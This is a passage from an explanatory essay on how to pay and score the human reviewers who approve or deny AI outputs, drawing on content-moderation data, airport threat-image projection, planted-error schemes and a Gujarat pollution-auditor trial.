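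That contract also worked when a third of the applications were bad. An officer who judged every application correctly could earn up to 33 rupees more per application than one who approved everything. If only one in 1,000 were bad, that gain would be a tenth of a rupee. To make approving everything unprofitable again, the bank would have to raise the penalty from 100 rupees to about 50,000, or two and a half months' pay for the typical officer.

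A bank sees its wrong approvals when borrowers default, but it never learns whether a declined applicant would have repaid, which is why the contracts have only one payment for declining. With AI agents, by contrast, wrong denials are usually easier to notice than wrong approvals, so an employer that based reviewers' pay only on the mistakes it discovered could end up penalising them mainly for saying no.

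## Content moderators between users' appeals and victims' harm

Social media companies use AI to find posts that may break their rules, and pay people called moderators to decide some of the cases. A post can pass through four stages:

1. Software scans the post, then leaves it alone, removes it or sends it to a moderator. Users can also report it.
2. The moderator keeps or removes the post.
3. A quality team re-examines a sample of moderators' decisions.
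4. The author can appeal against a removal. In the European Union, someone who reported the post can also appeal against a decision to keep it.

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) reports that software made 81% of the 23.8 million removals of users' content in the EU in the first half of 2025. The automated share was only 15% for bullying and harassment, where decisions depend more on context.

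A moderator who always agreed with the AI would be harsh toward people whose posts it flagged and lenient toward people whose posts it passed but users reported. When the software flags a post, the moderator approves its recommendation by removing the post, so a wrong approval takes down a post that should have stayed up. When a user reports a post that the software passed, the moderator agrees with the AI by keeping it up.

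### Who complains about each mistake

Users usually notice when a moderator removes their posts. A post left up may hurt people who never learn that a moderator reviewed it, such as someone who loses money to a scam that another user had reported.

Suppose 30% of wrong removals and 10% of wrong decisions to keep a post come to light, and both mistakes then cause the moderator equal trouble. By the same reasoning as for judges and regulators, a moderator who wants to avoid trouble should remove a post only if the chance that it breaks the rules is above 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. This assumes that complaints reach the moderator. If another team handles appeals and never reports back, complaints can't influence the moderator's next decision.

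People who report posts do complain when Facebook keeps them, almost as often as authors complain about removals, but they succeed much less often.

| Appeals to Facebook in the EU, first half of 2025 | Number | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Against removing a post | 2.25 million | 35% |
| Against keeping a reported post | 1.94 million | 10% |

For advertising and other business content, only 803 of 306,193 appeals by reporters led to a removal, or about 0.3%. Facebook earns money from advertisements it keeps, so it has less reason to side with the people who report them. But people may also report advertisements they merely find annoying, and the figures don't separate those from scams.

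Organised groups can complain on behalf of scattered victims, much as public advocates represent electricity customers. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, reviews platforms' decisions free of charge for users. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 2,100 decisions to leave a post up and nearly 600 removals where the centre could examine the content. The centre disagreed with the platform in 63% of the decisions to leave a post up and 52% of the removals. Three civil society organisations brought more than 1,000 of the disputes about posts left up. They chose which posts to dispute, so these percentages are not the platforms' overall error rates.

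Platforms can ignore the centre's decisions. After a Champions League football match in March 2026, the nonprofit Vigilia Tech disputed hundreds of racist posts on Instagram. The centre ruled against Instagram's owner, Meta, in all 20 cases it had reviewed, but several of the posts stayed up.

Complaints from recognised experts seem to carry more weight. The EU's Digital Services Act lets national regulators appoint "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports of illegal content receive priority. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed or restricted content after 79% of their notices, compared with 19% of users' notices. Another 339 trusted flagger notices, which Meta couldn't assign to Facebook or Instagram, led to no action. If all of them concerned Facebook, the 79% would fall to 43%. Trusted flaggers probably also choose clearer cases, which would make their notices more successful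 even if moderators treated all notices alike.

### What reversals on appeal leave out

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. These reversals are a poor measure of moderators' accuracy.

Suppose two moderators each review 1,000 posts, 100 of which break the rules. One removes all 100 and ten harmless posts, and the platform restores five of the ten on appeal. The other removes only the 20 most blatant posts, and none are restored. The second moderator has a perfect record on reversals despite leaving up 80 bad posts, because restoring a post can only correct a removal. Reporters' appeals reveal some of the bad posts left up, but only when someone saw the post, reported it and then appealed the decision.

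Reversals can't even measure wrong removals reliably, because users decide which ones to appeal. If 24 of 1,000 removals are wrong, the platform is right 97.6% of the time. But if all 24 of those users appeal, along with 28 whose posts did break the rules, the platform should reverse 24 of 52 appeals, or 46%.

TikTok reported that in the second half of 2025 it reversed its decision in 46.2% of complaints (Maynard, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*) and that 97.6% of its automated removals were later confirmed as accurate (Mobile Marketing Reads, *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*). The example shows how both percentages could be true, but the totals are harder to reconcile. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions, whereas 2.4% of its automated removals would be only about 2.5 million. The complaints probably also cover other decisions, such as account bans.

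YouTube reversed its decision in only 9.6% of complaints in the same period. It may have made better initial decisions or been less willing to admit mistakes. It also suspended 1.5 million users for complaints that it considered plainly unfounded, which could discourage other users from appealing.

Maynard also reports that outside reviewers sided against platforms in 85.5% of the disputes they decided in that half-year. Much of that gap may reflect missing evidence. Appeals Centre Europe automatically decides for the user when a platform fails to send the content, and it made 72% of its decisions this way in the year to March 2026. Users won 88% of its decisions overall, but 59% of those where it could examine the content.

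Finding the bad posts that moderators miss requires a random sample of what is still on the platform. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) took such a sample from the social network Bluesky. Its reviewers judged that 83.7% of the posts Bluesky had moderated were unsafe under Bluesky's categories, but they also found 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe. At that rate, every million posts would include 27,000 unsafe ones, and a count of successful appeals would not include any of them.

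### Time limits and agreement scores

People who moderated TikTok videos have described demanding targets in lawsuits, though these are allegations rather than court findings. According to Tubefilter (2022), moderators alleged in one complaint that they worked 12-hour shifts, could spend no more than 25 seconds on a video, and had to be at least 80% accurate. In another complaint, quoted by the South China Morning Post, moderators alleged that they watched three to ten videos at once. *Court Greenlights TikTok Content Moderators’ Lawsuit* (Goldman, 2023) describes a case in which the alleged accuracy target was as high as 95% and some moderators allegedly watched thousands of videos a day. After an hour for lunch and two 15-minute breaks, a 12-hour shift leaves time for about 1,500 videos of 25 seconds each, so watching thousands would require spending less time on each or watching several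 at once.

Companies often measure a moderator's accuracy by agreement with an auditor or with the team that wrote the policy. The moderator then scores best by predicting what the auditor or team will decide. Suppose a moderator thinks there is a 70% chance that a post is harmless satire, but auditors have removed six out of ten similar posts. Removing the post gives a 60% chance of agreement, so a moderator who cares only about the score removes it. Likewise, a moderator who removes a post because it contains a local slur may lose a point if the auditor doesn't know the word.

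It can be reasonable for moderators to predict what the policy team would decide, because the team decides what the rules mean and users deserve the same treatment whichever moderator they get. Agreement becomes harmful when auditors repeatedly make the same mistake, because moderators then have a reason to copy it.

A simple agreement score also counts every mistake equally, so a missed death threat counts the same as a wrongly removed joke. Depending on the mix of posts, moderators can score well by removing or keeping everything without reading it. If 83.7% of a queue broke the rules, as among Bluesky's moderated posts, a moderator who removed everything would agree with a perfect auditor 83.7% of the time and meet an 80% target. If only 2.7% did, as in the random sample, a moderator who kept everything would score 97.3%, enough for a 95% target. Two-sided scoring, which weights wrong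 approvals and wrong denials by the harm they cause, would make both strategies less attractive.

### Seeing the AI's label first

An AI's label can make moderators and auditors agree with each other even when the label is wrong. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) illustrates how this might happen. Five reviewers checked 120 AI-made video advertisements for mistakes, such as showing a product incorrectly, after other AI models had flagged possible problems. One reviewer marked far fewer scenes than a newcomer did when the flags were hidden, but marked 59% when they were visible, close to the 64% that colleagues marked.

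The reviewers accepted 75% of the flags about products, although only 46% had been correct when checked against labels from people who hadn't seen the flags. If the flags were equally accurate in the main test, the reviewers wrongly accepted at least 29 of every 100 flags. But a flag can draw attention to a real flaw that an unaided person would overlook. The main test had no independent labels, so it can't show whether reviewers accepted flags because the flags helped them find real flaws or because they trusted the flags too much.

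*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared raters who saw an AI's judgment with raters who worked unaided. When the AI was wrong, showing its judgment with evidence and reasoning roughly halved the odds that a rater would answer correctly. Showing the wrong judgment alone lowered the odds less, by an amount that could be due to chance. Explanations can therefore make a wrong judgment more persuasive, whereas better evidence helped people reject unsafe requests from coding agents.

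The way the AI presents its help may matter as much as its accuracy. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) studied people reporting illegal content with AI assistance. When the AI made errors, participants were more likely to choose the right legal category if it had an "evaluative" design, which helps people weigh the options instead of just recommending one. The design did not reliably improve their explanations. These participants were acting as users, and the other two studies also tested people outside ordinary social media moderation. None of them faced an angry author or an accuracy quota, so moderators might trust an AI's label more or less than they did.

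### Fines for leaving illegal posts up

Laws can make keeping a post more expensive than removing it. From 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act required large platforms to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures. The law set no comparable fine for removing legal posts. Critics predicted that platforms would remove anything doubtful.

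The prediction follows from the threshold formula. If a platform expects to lose €1,000 by keeping an illegal post and €10 by removing a legal one, it should remove any post with more than about a 1% chance of being illegal. Among posts just above that threshold, it would remove roughly 99 legal posts for every illegal one.

The Digital Services Act, which has since replaced most of the German law, allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. But it also requires platforms to explain removals and handle appeals, so a company can be fined for ignoring users whose content it wrongly removed. This should weaken the lean toward removal, although explaining and reconsidering a decision costs much less than a large fine.

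Excess removal is hard to measure because platforms' own rules forbid many legal posts. The European Commission says that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms. Facebook checks a reported post against its rules before considering the law. EU users sent it nearly 654,000 notices alleging illegality. About 121,000 led to removal under Facebook's rules, and only about 5,000 led to a restriction for illegality. Facebook might apply its rules correctly and still remove speech that the law protects. Fear of fines may also have influenced the rules themselves, and comparing individual decisions can't show whether it did.

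Facebook took no action on about four in five of these notices, so the threat of fines doesn't make it remove everything users call illegal. Many of the notices may have been unfounded.

A large maximum fine may also fail to make a platform hire enough moderators. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a system in which AI chose the posts that people reviewed. The number of moderators that platforms reported could prevent only a little of the exposure to hate speech. Hiring enough moderators to prevent most engagement with it would have cost less than the maximum fines. But a platform compares that cost with the fine it expects to pay, and a €100 million fine with a 5% chance of being imposed justifies spending only €5 million to avoid it.

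Fully automatic removal wouldn't solve the problem in this simulation either. It would delete a lot of harmless content or miss a substantial share of the hate speech, mainly because ordinary insults and profanity resemble hate speech.

### Meta's move toward fewer removals

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would make fewer mistaken removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. Meta kept searching automatically for illegal and severe content but relied more on users' reports for the rest. It also raised the confidence its software needed before removing a post and sometimes required several layers of review.

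Requiring more reviewers to agree on a removal protects harmless posts but lets more bad ones stay up. If each reviewer, judging independently, would remove 80% of bad posts and 10% of harmless ones, requiring two to agree cuts removals of harmless posts from 10% to 1%, but also cuts removals of bad posts from 80% to 64%.

Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the total reduction at more than 75%. Part of the reduction came from removing less content. According to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025), removals, including those for hateful content and bullying, fell by as much as half. Halving removals would halve the number of mistakes even if the same share of removals were wrong.

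The share of wrong removals also seems to have fallen. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of the first half of 2026. However, Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company calculates this figure by re-examining a sample of removed content, so it doesn't measure how many posts were wrongly left up.

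Meta publishes "prevalence", an estimate of the share of viewed content that breaks its rules. Prevalence changed little in most categories after January 2025, but it rose for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and work to reduce mistaken removals |
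| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mainly changes in reviewers' training and workflow, which affected labelling |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection software |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The explanations for the third and fourth quarters of 2025 come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Prevalence roughly tripled, but the change in labelling makes it impossible to say how much more violent content people saw. Stable figures for other categories are also hard to interpret because, as the digital rights organisation SMEX (2025) points out, Meta also changed what counts as a violation. If the rules now permit an insult, it no longer counts towards the prevalence of hate speech, however many people see it.

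The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit critical of Meta's change, used AI to classify nearly eight million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US Congress. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) reports that threats of violence rose from 1,800 in the six months before the change to 7,600 in the six months after. But total comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta had begun to recommend more political content. Per 10,000 comments, threats rose from about 8 to 14 and targeted hate from about 31 to 54, while bullying and harassment stayed at about 71.

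Meta disputed the conclusions and said that hate speech had remained stable throughout 2025. The study is weak evidence that the new policy caused the increase, because the AI's classifications were only about 79% accurate and political anger could have grown for other reasons. Many of the comments the study highlighted reportedly disappeared from Facebook shortly before publication. If Meta removed them because of the study, publicity led to their removal after the victims' own reports had failed to.

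Meta is now giving more of these decisions to AI. It reported about 5,900 moderators for the EU in 2026, down from about 7,700 in March, according to Social Media Today. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares new systems with its most experienced reviewers before using them. Quotas and complaints won't put pressure on the software, but managers still set the confidence threshold for removing a post, and they hear from angry users, advertisers and regulators.

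## Scoring and paying reviewers for correct decisions

Employers can easily count a reviewer's decisions and approvals, because counting doesn't require knowing which decisions were right. Paying reviewers based on these counts usually makes review worse.

### Targets that backfire

If a firm pays 10 cents a decision, a reviewer who reads each request for 30 seconds earns $12 an hour, while one who approves each request in three seconds without reading it earns $120. Approving becomes even more attractive if a denial needs a written reason. The American bank that paid its loan officers partly for volume and speed made more loans and had more defaults.

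A manager who worries about delay might ask reviewers to approve at least 97% of requests. At the company's 1% threshold, the earlier reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 would on average deny 167 of 1,000 requests and stop 8.4 of the 10 harmful ones. Under the 97% target, they could deny only 30 and would stop about five harmful ones. If 50 of the 1,000 requests were harmful in a bad week, even a reviewer with perfect judgment would have to approve 20 of them to meet the target.

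A manager who worries about harm might instead set a quota of at least 3% denials. In a week with 1,000 requests and none harmful, reviewers would have to deny 30 requests wrongly, and they would probably pick ones from people who are unlikely to complain. They could also meet the quota by denying 30 requests at random.

Paying reviewers only for catching harmful requests is no better. If a reviewer earns $50 for each harmful request they stop and loses nothing for a wrong denial, they can earn the maximum by denying everything. With 10 harmful requests in 1,000, that is $500, as much as a reviewer who makes no mistakes would earn. At $100 each, the 990 wrong denials would cost the company $99,000, almost as much as the $100,000 it would lose if the reviewer approved everything.

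### A score for both kinds of mistake

Two-sided scoring deducts points for wrong approvals and wrong denials in proportion to the damage they do. In the database example, blocking a harmless command cost the company $100 and running a harmful one cost $10,000, so the company can deduct 1 point for a wrong denial and 100 for a wrong approval. A reviewer who wants to lose as few points as possible then denies when the chance of harm is above 1/101, or about 1%, just as the company would. The table scores several reviewers on 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful.

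| Reviewer | Harmful requests stopped | Wrong denials | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Denies everything | 10 | 990 | 990 |
| Denies 30 at random | 0.3 | 29.7 | 1,000 |
| d′ of 2, denies above 25% | 2.3 | 3 | 776 |
| d′ of 2, denies above 1% | 8.4 | 158 | 316 |
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 0 |

None of the strategies that skip the reading does well. The company can also award points instead of deducting them, which is useful when reviewers earn too little to pay fines. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* derives the best criterion for any table of rewards, and that criterion depends on the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Awarding 1 point for approving a harmless item and 100 for stopping a harmful one would therefore produce the same threshold as deducting those amounts for the corresponding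 mistakes.

The points must also be worth enough to outweigh friction. In the earlier example, the reviewer lost 1 to friction from a denial and 4 on average from a wrong approval. If a point is worth a tenth as much to the reviewer as avoiding the friction of one denial, adding the score lowers their threshold from 25% only to about 8%. The threshold falls to 1.9% if a point is worth as much as avoiding that friction, and to 1.1% if it is worth ten times as much.

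The company could also stop penalizing wrong denials, since friction already discourages them. If a point mattered to reviewers as much as the friction does, this would bring the threshold to just under 1%. But friction varies, and a reviewer who didn't mind complaints could deny everything without penalty.

People respond less to unequal rewards than this arithmetic implies. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets faster and more accurately than equal rewards did, but that rarity still affected their performance more than reward did. In *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, people set their criteria poorly in a very hard memory test where the best strategy was to give nearly the same answer every time. One explanation discussed in the paper is that they disliked the monotony. Reviewers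 who can barely tell good requests from bad ones may similarly deny a few just to feel that they are doing the job.

### Why a 100-point penalty is hard to use

Suppose a reviewer handles 200 items a day for 20 days a month, and the AI gets 0.1% of them wrong, or about four a month. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors misses 1.6 a month on average and loses 160 points, while one who catches 80% misses 0.8 and loses 80. Because the numbers are so small, the better reviewer will have fewer misses in only about 56% of months. They will tie in 25%, and the worse reviewer will have fewer misses in 19%. These figures assume that the company discovers every miss. If it discovers one in ten, both reviewers will have no recorded misses in most months.

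The penalty can also be unfair to reviewers who do the riskiest work. A reviewer of database commands might face eight errors a month, and a reviewer of documentation only one. If both catch 80%, the first loses 160 points a month on average and the second loses 20. The company could assign items at random or compare only reviewers with similar work. Otherwise, good reviewers have a reason to avoid risky work, where the company needs them most.

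A large penalty also deters less once a reviewer has few points left to lose. Suppose a reviewer starts the month with a bonus of 150 points, which can't fall below zero. After one discovered miss, they have 50 points left, so they can lose only 50 for the next one. Their threshold rises to about 2%, and after another miss they have no reason under the scoring to deny anything.

### Second reviews

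To score accuracy, someone has to find out which decisions were right. In a second review, another person independently re-examines a random sample of decided items. If the company re-examines 5% of the 4,000 items, the sample will contain 0.2 AI errors on average. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors, the company would find a wrong approval about once a year. To keep the average penalty right, it would have to deduct 2,000 points for each one it finds, because the sample misses 19 out of 20 wrong approvals.

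Second reviews are much better at finding wrong denials than wrong approvals. If the reviewer denies 120 items a month, the company can re-examine half of them and have 60 cases to learn from. It can find more wrong approvals by concentrating on risky items. If half of the AI's errors fall in the riskiest 5% of the work, re-examining all 200 of those items would include two errors a month, compared with an average of 0.2 in a random sample of the same size.

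The second reviewer shouldn't see the original decision, because it could influence theirs. Even then, two people may miss the same things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier research in which, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too.

### Planted errors

An employer can avoid waiting for rare errors by planting known ones. Yin and colleagues, who proved that accuracy pay becomes ever more expensive as AI improves, propose this as the solution. Their scheme has four steps:

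1. The employer turns each item into a test with probability ρ (rho), by making the AI's answer wrong.
2. The reviewer knows how often this happens but not which items are tests.
3. The reviewer decides how much effort to spend before knowing whether an item is a test.
4. The employer pays a bonus, b, for each planted error that the reviewer corrects.

If the reviewer doesn't mind risk, the best level of effort, e, satisfies:

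ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here q′(e) is how much a little more effort raises the chance of catching an error, and c′(e) is how much it adds to the reviewer's burden. The reviewer puts in more effort until the extra expected bonus no longer exceeds the extra burden. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the equation, so the incentive to check remains even if the AI becomes nearly perfect.

In the earlier example, a check cost 10 cents of effort and caught 80% of errors. If the employer plants errors in 2% of items and pays a bonus b for each one caught, checking is worthwhile when 0.02 × 0.8 × b is at least 10 cents, so the bonus must be at least $6.25. At that bonus, a reviewer who checks everything earns an average of 10 cents an item. Paying for every correct item would cost $125 an item at an AI error rate of 0.1%.

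The scheme needs a change before it can work for approvals. Yin and colleagues mainly have data labelling in mind, where a worker earns the bonus by supplying the right label. A reviewer who only approves or denies could catch every planted error by denying everything, and earn 12.5 cents an item without reading anything. The employer can prevent this by charging at least 13 cents for each wrong denial.

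Planted errors also let the company measure a reviewer's catch rate much more precisely. If it plants errors in 2% of 4,000 monthly items, it gets 80 tests a month, enough to estimate a 60% catch rate to within about 11 percentage points. With only the AI's four natural errors, the margin of error would be about 48 points, even if the company discovered all four.

Planted errors also solve much of the problem with large penalties. In this example they are 20 times as common as real errors, so the company can deduct 5 points for missing a planted error instead of 100 for missing a real one. The average deduction stays the same, provided the company doesn't also deduct points for missing real errors.

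| Per month | Real errors only | Planted errors only |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 4 | 80 |
| Points lost per miss | 100 | 5 |
| Average loss at a 60% catch rate | 160 | 160 |
| Average loss at an 80% catch rate | 80 | 80 |
| Chance that the better reviewer has fewer misses | 56% | Over 99% |

At $1.25 a point, 5 points are worth $6.25, the same as the bonus that made checking worthwhile. A wrong denial then costs the reviewer $1.25, well above the 13 cents needed to discourage them from denying everything.

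The 80 tests take less than half a day of the reviewer's month. The employer must also prepare them and make sure that a planted command can't run if the reviewer approves it. In code review, the employer must remove a planted bug before anyone builds on the code.

So far, the evidence that this payment scheme works comes from simulations. Yin and colleagues simulated workers who chose their effort exactly as the theory predicts, and used their labels to estimate figures from a political survey and a protein dataset. The scheme cost roughly 70 to 80% less than the alternatives for the same precision. Real reviewers might misjudge the planting rate, dislike being tested or get bored.

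### False threats in airport scanners

Airports have used planted errors for decades. While a security officer examines X-ray images of passengers' bags, software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to some of them, usually 1 to 4%. This method is called threat image projection. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the messages that appear when the officer finds the false threat, misses it, or raises an alarm when there was none. In the last case, staff inspect the bag.

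Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They also analysed covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security and officers found the item 79% of the time. An officer whose score on false threats was one standard deviation higher had roughly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item, so the scores partly predict performance on real objects.

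Employers need to test each reviewer many times before they can compare reviewers fairly. The usual measure is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.7 for a rough comparison, and at least 0.8 if the score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. On average, officers needed 125 tests in half a year to reach 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. If reviewers of AI differed as much as these officers, an employer who gave each reviewer 80 tests a month would reach 0.8 in about three months and 0.9 in about six.

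The number required roughly doubled over the four years because the officers' scores rose and became harder to tell apart. The officers may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the pictures, since the airport replaced as little as 10% of them a year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest pictures once the average catch rate approaches 90%.

It is less certain that false threats make officers better at finding real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which officers found more threats at airports that had adopted the system than at others. But those airports may have differed in other ways, and much of the performance data is secret.

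Becker and colleagues tested the idea in four experiments with students, who searched for a particular letter among similar ones. Planting extra targets helped students find the other targets in every experiment. In the last one, the share of those other targets they found rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, with false alarms below 2%. The improvement didn't clearly depend on telling students whether they had found the planted targets. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common.

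If so, planting 2% of items may help much less, because a quarter of the displays in that experiment were planted. The students also gained little or nothing on targets that didn't resemble the planted ones. When every planted target was a T, they became no better at finding an O. A reviewer who keeps seeing planted file deletions may similarly get better at spotting deletions but no better at spotting leaks of customer data.

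In other studies, people caught more targets partly by raising more alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research that tried seven remedies for missing rare targets, including working in pairs and forced delays. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms.

Chen and Howe compared planted targets with double reading, in which two people search every image, while keeping the workload the same. Planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In an experiment with simulated tumours, planted targets led people to find more of the real targets but also raise more false alarms, without a convincing gain in sensitivity. In a version with letters, people tried harder with planted targets, searching for 22.8 seconds before reporting no target, compared with 13.5 seconds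 under double reading. The study had only seven pairs of initial searchers, so it could have missed a moderate gain in sensitivity.

Even a change in criterion alone would help a reviewer who approves too much, but it would hurt one who already denies at the right point.

### Tests that reviewers recognise or come to expect

If reviewers can spot planted items before checking them, they can collect the bonus and ignore everything else. Yin and colleagues show that effort on an ordinary item depends on how likely the reviewer thinks it is to be a test. If the reviewer's estimate falls from 2% to 1.6%, the bonus in the example must rise from $6.25 to about $7.80 to motivate the same effort, and if the estimate falls to zero, no bonus is large enough.

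The safest tests are real mistakes that the AI made in the past and someone corrected, because they look like the AI's other errors. An employer with too few of these may also have to plant errors in correct outputs. When finding an error is most of the work, it matters less whether the reviewer can tell it was planted. For example, an editor who notices a planted factual mistake only after reading the paragraph has already made the effort the employer wanted.

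False threats in airports sometimes look artificial. A bomb may lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray or seem to pass through the heel of a shoe. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 officers examine images from a real airport. About one in six false threats had such flaws. Odd angles made a threat easier to find, but Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that removing them would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

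A larger problem was that the software often put threats in nearly empty bags or trays of loose items. Leaving out the simplest images lowered the catch rate by about 10 percentage points. A smuggler would probably choose a cluttered bag, so the scores overstate how many real threats officers would find. An employer testing reviewers of AI would make the same mistake if it planted an obvious deletion command when real errors tend to be buried in long scripts.

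Frequent tests can also make reviewers overestimate how common real errors are. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2 and the company deducts 100 points for a missed planted error, as it would for a real one. With errors planted in 2% of items, the reviewer's best strategy would produce about 1,050 wrong denials a month, compared with 63 without planting. Deducting only 5 points for a missed planted error would bring the figure back to about 63, but this assumes that reviewers adjust to the points. If planted errors make harm feel common, as the experiments suggest, reviewers may deny too much whatever the deduction.

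The opposite danger arises after an alarm. Buser and colleagues warn that officers who encounter threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no false threat, so they recommend keeping the covert tests with real objects. A developer might similarly assume a strange request is a test, and relax on learning that it isn't.

Employers also need to plant harmless items that look suspicious. A reviewer who catches 60% of planted errors has a d′ of 1.9 if they wrongly deny 5% of these harmless items, but only 0.8 if they wrongly deny 30%. Ordinary items can't fully replace these tests, because most look so safe that even a careless reviewer would approve them.

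Many airports don't know how often their officers raise false alarms. Buser and colleagues report that some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores on fake threats, and these scores usually measure only the share caught. The system they studied counted rejected bags without separating false alarms from bags that broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. Adding fake threats to images of passengers' bags can't test for false alarms, but some systems insert images of whole bags, including safe ones. A company could similarly test its reviewers with a deletion command that removes only temporary files, giving enough context for a careful reviewer to see that it is safe.

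### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest field evidence for changing reviewers' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where private auditors measure the pollution from factories and report it to the regulator. A false report that a factory meets the limit is a wrong approval. Normally, each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who reports a breach may lose the customer. Some factories paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost.

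Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial that covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. For a random half, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
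- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within two weeks or so. Auditors knew the 20% chance in advance.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. 3ie (2019), an organisation that helped to fund the trial, describes this as a bonus for accurate reporting.

Under the usual system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the limit, and many of these were just below it. The changes made such false readings 80% less likely. The effect was similar within individual auditors who worked under both systems at the same time, so the improvement didn't come from using more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

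Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They found signs that accuracy pay improved reporting further in the second year, but they didn't randomise it separately. Auditors might also have improved with practice or started taking the repeat visits more seriously.

The auditors had an unusually strong reason to be lenient, so there was a lot to correct. Second reviews also suited the task, because false readings were common and another agency could repeat the measurement. With 29% of readings false, checking 20 would uncover about six false ones. The AI in the earlier example had an error rate of 0.1%, so a company would have to check about 1,000 items to find one error.

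### Deferred pay and clawback

When harm takes months to appear, an employer can hold back part of a reviewer's bonus until then (deferred pay) or take back a bonus it has already paid (clawback). Both keep the reviewer's money at stake for longer, but deferring pay can also reduce effort, as it did for the loan officers in India when their pay came three months later.

Neither helps much if the employer can't trace the harm. With the earlier figures (a 10% chance of tracing and 80% weight for a delayed loss), the penalty must be 1,250 points to have the same effect as a certain loss of 100 points today. If the employer traces only 2% of harms, the penalty must be 6,250 points. A planted error has a similar effect with a penalty of 5 points, because the employer discovers every miss immediately.

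A penalty based on harm alone also punishes good decisions that turn out badly. A reviewer who approves 3,000 requests a year, each with a 0.05% chance of harm, has a 78% chance of approving at least one that causes harm, even though every approval is correct under the company's 1% threshold. A company that takes back the bonus after any harmful approval will push careful reviewers to deny too many requests or to leave.

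An employer can use deferred pay fairly if it knows who approved the item and what they saw, the approval was a main cause of the harm, and the harm usually appears before the money is due. Bank loans often meet these conditions. A bank can trace each loan to an officer, and most defaults at the Indian lender came within months. A deleted production database may also meet them. A data leak that required dozens of individually harmless approvals does not, and neither does a drug whose side effects appear four years later.

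Before taking money back, the employer could ask a second reviewer to judge the same request without revealing what happened. If the second reviewer also approves it, the first was probably unlucky. The employer could mix the request with several harmless ones, since a reviewer given a single old request would guess that it had gone wrong.

Clawback also misses wrong denials, because they rarely cause an incident that anyone investigates. The employer would still need second reviews of denials. Otherwise, clawback would replace reviewers' lean toward approval with a lean toward refusal.

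### Outcome reports and when to demand an explanation

Outcome reports show reviewers what happened after their decisions, whether or not those outcomes affect their pay. Reviewers can learn from them which warning signs matter, but when harm is rare, reporting on every decision may make reviewers more lenient. A reviewer who learns that 999 approvals were fine and one wasn't has good reason to expect the next request to be fine too.

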